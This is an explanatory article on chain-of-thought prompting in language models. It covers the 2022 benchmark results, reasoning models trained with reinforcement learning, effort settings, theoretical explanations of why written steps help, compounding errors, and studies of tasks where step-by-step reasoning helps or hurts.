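# Prompting language models to reason step by step: chain of thought, short drafts, automated prompt search, and their limits

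## Language models, prompts and step-by-step answers

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are the chain of thought, often shortened to CoT. The alternative is direct answering, where the prompt asks for the final answer and the model writes nothing else. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that one very large model solved about three times as many school arithmetic problems when it wrote out steps, with no retraining. Many models on sale in 2026 produce long reasoning whether or not anyone asks for it, so the 2022 results are not a guide to how much CoT prompting helps them.

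### Tokens, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text, or token, comes next. A token is often a whole word, but rarer words break into parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one common method that splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" but leaves "beautiful" and "summer" whole. Tokens are a compromise between whole words and single letters. A vocabulary of whole words would be impractically large and would fail on any word missing from it, and single letters would make every text very long.

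The model generates its answer one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the end, and the cycle starts again. In symbols, the probability of a text is a product:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model itself has written. If the model has just written "23 − 20 = 3", that 3 is part of the input for the next token.

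A language model turns input into probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. Large models have billions of them. Training sets their values. The model predicts a token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next prediction is closer. Fine-tuning continues this process on examples of a particular task. A prompt is the text that the user supplies when the model runs, and changing it does not change the weights. Anyone can rewrite a prompt in a minute and go back to the old one, whereas fine-tuning requires a collection of examples, computing time and access to the weights.

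A prompt can include worked examples for the model to imitate, called exemplars. A few-shot prompt has a handful of exemplars, while a zero-shot prompt has only the question and perhaps an instruction.

### Tennis balls and apples

The best-known illustration comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. The model then has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has left if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more.

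In the direct version, the exemplar's answer reads only "The answer is 11." The model copied that form and gave the wrong answer, 27. In the other version, the exemplar's answer first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, then adds 5 + 6 = 11. The model copied that form too, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9. The two prompts differ only in the few words of working before the exemplar's final answer.

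Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer. With four exemplars and no fine-tuning, this raised one model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. In 2022, Wei and colleagues used ordinary language instead of a fixed notation and covered a much wider range of tasks. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, stressed that the method needed neither a large training set nor any change to the weights.

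### GSM8K and the result of 2022

GSM8K was the test that made the method famous. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced this set of 8,500 school word problems, with roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Models of the time did badly. Extrapolating from their fine-tuning runs, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of the period.

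Some problems in the set are broken. Cobbe and colleagues put the share below 2%, while *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) puts it at about 5% after a systematic relabelling. One of the three sample problems in the original paper appears to be broken. Six people share 36 cans of soda, of whom three drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 22 cans and leaves 14, but the official solution adds a stray 3 to the total drunk and arrives at 11. Errors on this scale matter when comparing two models that both score above 90%, but they have little bearing on the jumps in scores seen in 2022.

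Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand, steps included, and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests. On GSM8K they raised PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the training problems and paired with a second model, a verifier, to pick the most promising of many attempts. So eight examples in a prompt slightly beat a purpose-built system. (Wei and Zhou give 58%, a figure that includes an external calculator to do the sums. The plain figure is 56.9%.)

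The gain depended heavily on the size of the model, as these GSM8K scores from Wei and colleagues show:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
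| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models did slightly worse with steps. They produced fluent text that made no sense as arithmetic, and often didn't reach an answer that a program could read. Wei and colleagues concluded that the gains appear only in models of about 100 billion parameters. That threshold is approximate, since PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion.

The threshold also applies only to prompting, since a small model can evidently use written steps if it is trained to write them. A year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on full written solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. The same model solved 5.2% when fine-tuned to give just the final answer. Part of that difference may come from a calculator that did the arithmetic in the written solutions.

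Nor did every task gain. On the easiest arithmetic set, where one operation is enough, PaLM scored 94.1% with steps and 94.1% without.

### One sentence in place of the exemplars

Writing eight good exemplars takes some work, and different kinds of task need different ones. A few months after the first paper, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the exemplars in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their method, called zero-shot CoT, gives the model the question, begins its answer with the words "Let's think step by step", and lets the model continue.

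Without exemplars, the model has no example of how to end its response, so the final answer can appear anywhere in the text. Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice to get around this. The second prompt contained the question, the steps the model had just written, and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then took the first thing in the short reply that fitted the required format. If the model wrote "probably 375 and 376", the program recorded 375. Reading the answer out of a longer response is called answer extraction, and it is part of the method being measured. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, changing only the closing phrase raised the score for direct answering from 12.7% to 54.3%.

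Their main results come from text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model listed in the table above at 175 billion parameters. MultiArith is an older and easier set of word problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight exemplars, direct | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight exemplars with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The two middle rows are the surprising part. One general sentence did far more than eight solved problems whose solutions showed no working. PaLM gained about as much, going from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Exemplars with steps remained better than the bare sentence, though on GSM8K the margin was only eight points. (Wei and colleagues had measured 46.9% for the same model with the same exemplars. Small differences in how two teams run a test and read out the answers can move a score by that much.)

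On commonsense questions the sentence did not help. Accuracy on one such set, CommonsenseQA, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

### Models that write steps without being asked

Both 2022 methods prompt a model to write steps it would otherwise omit. Developers then trained models to write such steps by default. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that produces a long chain of thought before it responds to the user. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison described the new models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. The term "reasoning model" now usually means a model trained to produce long reasoning before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for it.

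OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a score for each attempt steers the change in its weights. On the 2024 exams of AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI also said that leading models now did so well on GSM8K that it was no longer useful for comparing them, three years after the estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters.

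The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It started from an ordinary base model and gave it mathematics, programming and logic questions inside a fixed template, which told the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A simple program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and, separately, for keeping to the format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

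The training procedure then compared each attempt with the others on the same question. If r is the reward for an attempt, its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, and it limits the size of each update. During 10,400 such rounds, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses steadily lengthened to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began checking its work and trying other approaches. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning.

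A single line in the prompt template asked for steps from the outset. The model learned during training to write at length and check its work, because attempts that did so more often ended in a right answer.

This first model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. That reward made the steps easier to follow but the results slightly worse. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's reasoning, and they outperformed the ordinary versions of the same models. The size threshold of 2022 thus applies to models that were prompted to reason step by step without being trained to do so.

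### Setting the effort

Developers can largely control how much current reasoning models reason through a setting. OpenAI's developer guide lists seven levels of "reasoning effort", from none through low, medium and high to max, though each model supports only some of them. The reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. API users cannot read these tokens but pay for them at the output rate. If the model reaches its token limit before answering, they can pay for reasoning and get no answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

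Anthropic's *Effort* describes five effort levels for Claude models, from low to max. The default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still reasons about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) presented the effort control as an answer to business customers' worries about their AI bills.

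Developers can no longer turn off reasoning in some of the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests with effort set to none, and Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a developer tries to disable its reasoning. A user can still ask these models for only the answer and will see only that, but the model may have reasoned at length before writing it. Changing the prompt alone therefore no longer gives a clean comparison between answering with and without steps on these models, as it did in 2022.

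Someone with a task and a model therefore has several decisions to make. It helps to know first why written steps change an answer, because this suggests which tasks might benefit. The user can then decide whether to ask for steps at all on this task with this model. If so, they have to word the prompt, and it may be worth shortening the steps, since every token adds time and expense. Anyone who means to read the steps as well as the answer has to decide how far to believe them. If the prompt still falls short, a program can search for a better one by trying many candidates on example tasks. The best candidate then has to beat the plain prompt on tasks that the search never used.

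## Why writing out steps can change the answer

Writing out steps can improve an answer in at least two ways. First, a model can read its intermediate results back as input, which lets it carry out more operations in sequence than it could before producing a single token. Second, a model may have learned each link in a chain of facts even if the first and last facts never appeared together in its training data, and writing out the links can help it connect them. However, every extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

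### One pass per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer updates the list at every position, using the output of the layer below at that position and earlier ones. The top layer's list at the last position gives the probabilities for the next token. Because each layer depends on the one below, a model with 60 layers can do only roughly 60 rounds of computation in sequence before it must produce a token. A longer question adds positions that the model can process in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of rounds.

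Writing a token gets around this limit because the token is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass starts from the result of the last one. To answer the apple problem directly, the model must subtract 20 from 23 and add 6 in one pass. Once it has written "23 − 20 = 3", it only has to add 3 and 6. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth" that grows in proportion to the length of the written solution.

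The written 3 is also a stored result. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives some evidence that models use their own text this way. It describes "iteration heads", parts of the attention mechanism (which moves information between positions) that concentrate on tokens the model has just generated in order to carry interim results forward. But *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the written text may be wrong, and that later computation may ignore it.

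### What a prompt changes

The effect of a prompt can be written as a sum over everything the model might write before its answer:

p(answer | question) = Σᵣ p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

Here r is one possible piece of working. The first factor is the probability that the model writes r, and the second is the probability of the answer once r is in the input. A prompt mainly changes the first factor. A request for the answer alone makes r almost certainly empty, whereas "Let's think step by step" makes the model much more likely to write out working. The second factor is then often much higher for the right answer, because hardly anything except 9 follows "3 + 6 =". The prompt stays in the input, so it can affect the second factor too.

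Suppose a model's written reasoning is sound 70% of the time, and the model answers correctly 98% of the time when its reasoning is sound and 10% of the time when it isn't. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 72%. A prompt that raises the share of sound reasoning to 80% raises accuracy to about 80%. Each run samples only one chain of reasoning, which is one reason the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

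### What a fixed stack of layers can compute

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, explains the gain more exactly. Feng and colleagues studied how models evaluate arithmetic expressions with brackets and solve systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number so that every value fits in one token.

Their negative result covers transformers that answer directly and have a fixed number of layers, a width that grows at most polynomially with the input length n, and internal numbers of about log n bits. For any such design, there is a problem size at which no choice of weights gets every case right. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. NC¹ circuits have simpler gates, but their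 depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but no one has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as open even the question of whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

For any maximum length, however, Feng and colleagues construct a five-layer transformer that solves every arithmetic expression up to that length if it writes out the steps, copying the expression line by line and carrying out one operation each time. Four layers are enough for the equations. The model's width does not have to grow with the problem.

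Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of tokens written:

| Tokens written, for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

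A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can follow five cups through a long series of shuffles, because the cups have only 120 possible arrangements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a corresponding problem as an example. Most theorists believe that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve it without writing out steps once the series is long enough. A model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle only has to work out the next one.

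The proof for longer chains has the model imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which moves a head along a tape to read and write symbols. Each token the model writes records one step of the machine, so the chain of thought serves as the machine's memory. To find the symbol under the head, the model adds up all past head movements to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there.

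This construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised version of a standard normalisation step. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a later proof, from 2026, that a model with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if it can write an unlimited number of tokens. They also place models that write only about log n tokens inside TC⁰, a tighter limit than Merrill and Sabharwal proved.

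These theorems describe what a model could do with some choice of weights. They do not show that training finds those weights or that a prompt elicits the ability. The negative results also do not apply to individual short problems. A large model may well solve a GSM8K question with three additions in one pass, however hard the general task is.

Feng and colleagues tested whether small models can learn such solutions. They trained transformers from scratch on the two mathematical tasks and two classic programming problems, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models trained on worked steps reached near-perfect accuracy, even on equations with five variables, whose solutions run to about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. The step-writing model also did well on expressions with 16 to 18 operators after training on expressions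 with at most 15. These results are good evidence that models can learn the solutions from many examples in a fixed format, but that setting is quite different from adding one sentence to a general-purpose model's prompt. Kolaitis and Sengupta still consider linking these theorems to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

### Equations, dots and late explanations

Wei and colleagues tested three simpler explanations in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each test they changed only what the exemplars showed.

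To test whether the steps help only because they set out the calculation, one experiment had the model write just an equation before the answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps, where the equation is easy to read off the question. It made little difference on GSM8K, which suggests that the model needed the sentences to turn the question into an equation.

Extra tokens of any kind might also improve the answer, since each one brings another pass through the layers. In a test of this, the model wrote a row of dots, one for each character in the equation, and then answered. It did about as well as when it answered directly.

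In the last test, the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, so the answer could not depend on the reasoning. This checked whether exemplars containing reasoning help just by making relevant knowledge easier for the model to use. Accuracy was again about the same as with direct answering. The test does not rule out that relevant words might help if they came before the answer, whether or not they formed an argument.

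The result with the dots has aged worst of the three.

### When dots do help

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for tasks on which meaningless filler tokens should help. One was a version of 3SUM, which asks whether a list contains three items whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in each position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With dots before the answer, a small transformer with 34 million parameters and four layers was right on 100% of lists of 12 items. Without dots, it was right on 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps.

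The dots help because the task splits into parts that don't depend on each other. At each dot, one layer can add a different pair of items, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes the sum. The answer position then gathers the results. Because the dots are processed in parallel, they make the computation wider but not deeper. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so unlike a written 3, it doesn't carry a result to the bottom layer of the next pass. A model with filler therefore remains inside TC⁰, even with a polynomial number of dots. Pfau and colleagues do not expect filler to help with problems outside that class, such as finding whether two points in a large network are connected.

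The models also needed specific training to use the dots. They succeeded when half their training examples showed written working that split into independent parts. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than without dots. Training on working in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, didn't help either. At the time, this explained why commercial models did not benefit from filler.

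Larger models have since gained the ability without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler (dots, counting or the alphabet) between the question and the answer. One task gave a small system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for 3da − 79. (The values run 51, 102, 81, 243, 164.) Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, which has a trillion, from 18% to 36%. The gains varied widely. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, filler raised its accuracy only from 21% to 24%. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

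Brauer and colleagues also converted the model's internal state at each layer and each dot into the token it made most likely. For a question like "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon", the first atomic number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not. In a simpler task with one fact, they copied the internal state at 100 dots from one question into another. The model then switched to the first question's answer in 13% of cases, so the content of those positions does influence its answer.

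With the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as they do without filler, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote its steps out, each value appeared just before the position where it was written. This fits well with the theory that dots give a single pass more room, while written results start a new pass. The 2022 result for dots alone therefore holds for the models of that year, but extra tokens alone can help some newer models.

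But they don't account for most of the benefit of written reasoning. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, padded short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Fuller explanations of about the same length were 2 to 25 points more accurate than the padded solutions. This need not conflict with the DeepSeek result, because a model that writes out a solution already does much of the computation that the dots would otherwise allow.

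### Does the order of the steps matter?

If a chain of thought works as a series of dependent steps, shuffling it ought to do serious damage. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tried this on finished chains. A model first wrote out its reasoning. They then gave that text, intact or scrambled, to the same or another model, which had to answer straight away. In one set-up with 1,500 multiple-choice questions, the results were:

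| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Chain as written | 84.2% |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered, and even disconnected words brought more than half of the gain. The pattern held across three sets of questions and eight combinations of models. Removing sentences such as "the answer is C" made almost no difference, so copying the conclusion does not explain the gain. Wikipedia passages of about the same length on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the words have to come from reasoning about the specific question.

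This finding is a problem for the idea that a model follows a finished argument line by line, as a careful reader would. It is much less of a problem for the serial account, because the chain was scrambled after it was written. The model that wrote the chain had to compute each result before using it in the next sentence, but another model can then find those results in almost any order. The experiment also gives some support to the version of the knowledge explanation that the late-reasoning test left open, in which the right words before the answer help even without an argument.

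### Linking facts that rarely appear together

Limited depth cannot be the whole explanation. Writing out steps adds no new data about the world, yet it can help even when a question only requires connecting two facts. For example, texts that mention a small river often name the town on it, and texts about the town often name its region, but few texts mention both the river and the region. A model trained on these texts may learn both facts and still predict the region poorly if it has to answer immediately.

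Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, built an artificial world to test this. They generated ten random networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 links through which some variables influence others. For each network they trained a separate transformer on a million samples, written as strings like "X80=0". Each sample showed only a small neighbourhood of the network, and some pairs of variables never occurred together. The test was to estimate the probability of one variable in such a pair given the other. If B lies between A and C, the link can be rebuilt from pieces the model has seen:

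P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the values of B

This is the earlier sum over r with B as the written step. An estimator with perfect knowledge would get the same result with or without B, but the trained models came closer to the true probability when they first generated values for variables in between (averaged over ten runs) than when they predicted C directly. Prystawski and colleagues call this difference the "reasoning gap". Generating intermediate variables brought no such benefit when the training samples showed the whole network apart from the held-out pairs, or showed neighbourhoods taken from the wrong network. Randomly chosen variables also did not provide the benefit that variables on the path did.

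The same idea applies to skills. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) considers a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and addition. This training does not include 7 × 26, but it covers every step needed to compute it: 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182.

Working one step at a time may also help by reducing interference between similar concepts. *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* compares this explanation with local structure and finds some support for both in word analogies. Local structure could explain why more distant analogies are harder, while words with similar meanings lowered performance and made people more likely to work in sequence.

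If the linking account is right, writing out steps should help most when the model is familiar with the parts of a question but not with their combination. If the model doesn't know one of the links, writing more text won't supply it.

### How errors build up

When a model works out 7 × 26 in steps, an error in the first product carries through to the answer. If each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a 10-step chain is right 82% of the time and a 30-step chain only 55%. Writing out steps therefore helps when the whole chain is more likely to be right than a direct answer. For a 10-step solution at this error rate, direct answering is better only if it is right more than 82% of the time.

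Self-correction changes these numbers a great deal. If the model catches and repairs half of its errors before going on, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%:

| Errors repaired | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| Half | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| Four-fifths | 96% | 89% | 67% |

Checking can also make answers worse, because a model may "correct" a step that was right. If 98% of steps are right before checking, and the model fixes a share c of its wrong steps but spoils a share f of its right ones, each step ends up right with probability 0.98 × (1 − f) + 0.02 × c. If c is one half, spoiling about 1% of right steps cancels the gain. A model that rarely errs has many more right steps to spoil than wrong ones to fix, so its checks have to be very accurate to help.

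Real chains do not follow this formula exactly, because errors tend to cluster in hard problems, some steps do not affect the answer, and the error rate depends on training. The 500-token solutions from Feng and colleagues' small models show how low that rate can get. Even 95% success over 500 tokens would require each token to be right 99.99% of the time.

There is some evidence that checking helps current models. Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter and longer solutions that followed the same plan. In most of the reasoning models, the extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. But the extra text included checks of earlier work more often when only the longer solution was right than when only the shorter one was. Restatement and elaboration showed no such pattern. This correlation does not prove that the checks fixed the errors.

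How much a check could fix also depends on the kind of mistake. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems by the larger LaMDA model. In 46%, the reasoning was correct except for an arithmetic error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% were based on a wrong reading of the problem or were incoherent, and redoing the arithmetic would not have corrected them.

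## Deciding whether to ask for steps at all

The benefit of reasoning depends mostly on the task, but the benefit of asking for it in the prompt depends mostly on the model. In 2022 the two were effectively the same, but a reasoning model may need thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve a problem and still gain nothing from the words "think step by step", because it would have reasoned anyway.

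### Tasks that gain from steps

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences to compare tasks. They found 110 that compared CoT prompting with direct answering, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. They then ran both kinds of prompt themselves on 14 models and 20 datasets.

In the published results, steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking where objects end up), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point difference as a win for chain of thought, because steps use more computation. A fair test would give direct answering the same amount, for example by combining its answers to several prompts.

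Their own experiments showed the same pattern. Asking for steps raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, but hardly changed it on commonsense and reading comprehension questions. Outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, steps brought a statistically significant gain in 59 of 182 comparisons (14 models on 13 datasets). Of those 59, 26 came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two large multiple-choice exams that include mathematics, and 10 came from StrategyQA, whose questions are meant to be broken into parts.

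Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought on MMLU came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The equals sign can't serve directly as a rule for choosing a prompt, because it may appear only in the response. A usable substitute is to ask whether a person would want pen and paper for the question.

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system, as 12 × 4 does. The question of where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day is not symbolic, although the answer (at a waterfall) takes a moment's thought. Murder mysteries fall in between, because the rule that the murderer has motive, means and opportunity is formal enough, but deciding who had a motive takes common sense.

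One study tested what the steps contribute by separating writing a plan from carrying it out. The plan was a short Python program for mathematics and a set of formal statements for logic. The model then answered straight from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to software to execute. Most of the gain usually came from working through the plan rather than from the plan alone, which fits the idea that written steps let a model compute and store intermediate results.

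The software beat the model's own working in most settings, even though Sprague and colleagues scored any plan that would not run as a random guess. So if a task is mainly calculation and the model can run code, letting it do so is probably better than asking for steps.

Most of these datasets have short or multiple-choice answers. On one dataset with long free-form answers, Sprague and colleagues had the models plan each response before writing it, which helped only mildly. The models they tested also predate most reasoning models, so the results are better evidence about which kinds of task benefit from step-by-step reasoning than about how much they benefit today.

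### Tasks on which steps do harm

Needless steps mainly waste tokens on commonsense questions, but they make answers much worse on some other tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for such tasks in psychology, which has several examples of people doing worse when they deliberate or put their thinking into words. They reasoned that steps should also hurt a model's performance if the cause of the human failure applies to the model. They chose six tasks and expected harm in three.

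One of the three used made-up grammars. The model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. In one comparison, GPT-4o was right 94.0% of the time when it answered directly and 62.5% when it reasoned step by step. A method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning reached only 64.6%. The paper's headline drop of 36.3 points compares the reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o, which differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

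In the second task, the model had to match a face to one of five photographs. In the third, it learned labels for ten vehicles over up to 15 rounds of guessing and feedback. One feature matched the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle had a unique colour that identified it.

| Model | Faces, direct | Faces, with steps | Rounds to learn vehicles, direct | Rounds with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
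| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The vehicle task shows the problem most clearly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got every label right by the second or third round. When it reasoned in steps, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature. The conversation contained all the correct labels, but the model probably kept reasoning its way to a general rule. Faces are different because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people recognise a face by how its parts relate but describe it one feature at a time.

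The analogy with human overthinking failed on the other three tasks, as Liu and colleagues had expected:

- People get worse at spotting a contradiction if they first explain how both statements could be true. GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such problems. Its direct answers were close to guessing, and logic is a subject where steps tend to help. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the models at answering directly, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.
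- People judge the water level in a tilted cup better by imagining the movement than by talking it through. The models have no experience of movement to draw on. They scored 35% to 42% when answering directly, and steps made no significant difference.
- People who saw 48 facts about four apartments, for one second each, chose worse after deliberating. A model can reread every fact in its prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly the best. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20%, but largely because it often failed to give an answer after deliberating.

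These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues accept that their changes to the tasks may have removed the human effect. They also compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues and found that their own included significantly more failures, and larger ones. Psychology is therefore a good place to look for harmful cases, though the comparison doesn't show that such cases are common. A user whose task resembles the harmful ones, such as recognising a style from examples, has good reason to try direct answering first.

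Built-in reasoning also helps on some tasks and hurts on others, according to work from 2026. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense, extended thinking helped when the model had to work out what a speaker meant socially, but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning is associated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, so the length itself probably caused some of the failures, even if harder questions also lead to longer reasoning.

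### Following exact instructions

Many practical prompts ask for a certain form as well as a correct answer, such as no commas, at least 400 words, or valid JSON. IFEval is a set of 541 such prompts, with requirements that a program can check. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for steps lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%.

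Li and colleagues read the responses to see why. After reasoning, models often focused on the content and missed a simple requirement, or broke one by adding a helpful explanation, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be in another language. Reasoning did help with some requirements, including producing valid JSON and using the letter q six times.

Training a model to reason can make it worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compares three reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and the reasoning models scored 12 to 23 points lower on IFEval. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because the extra training may have damaged instruction-following whether or not the model reasons on a particular question.

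Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided that problem by using Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning can be switched on and off while the weights and the prompt stay the same. Reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts for which the models met every requirement, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

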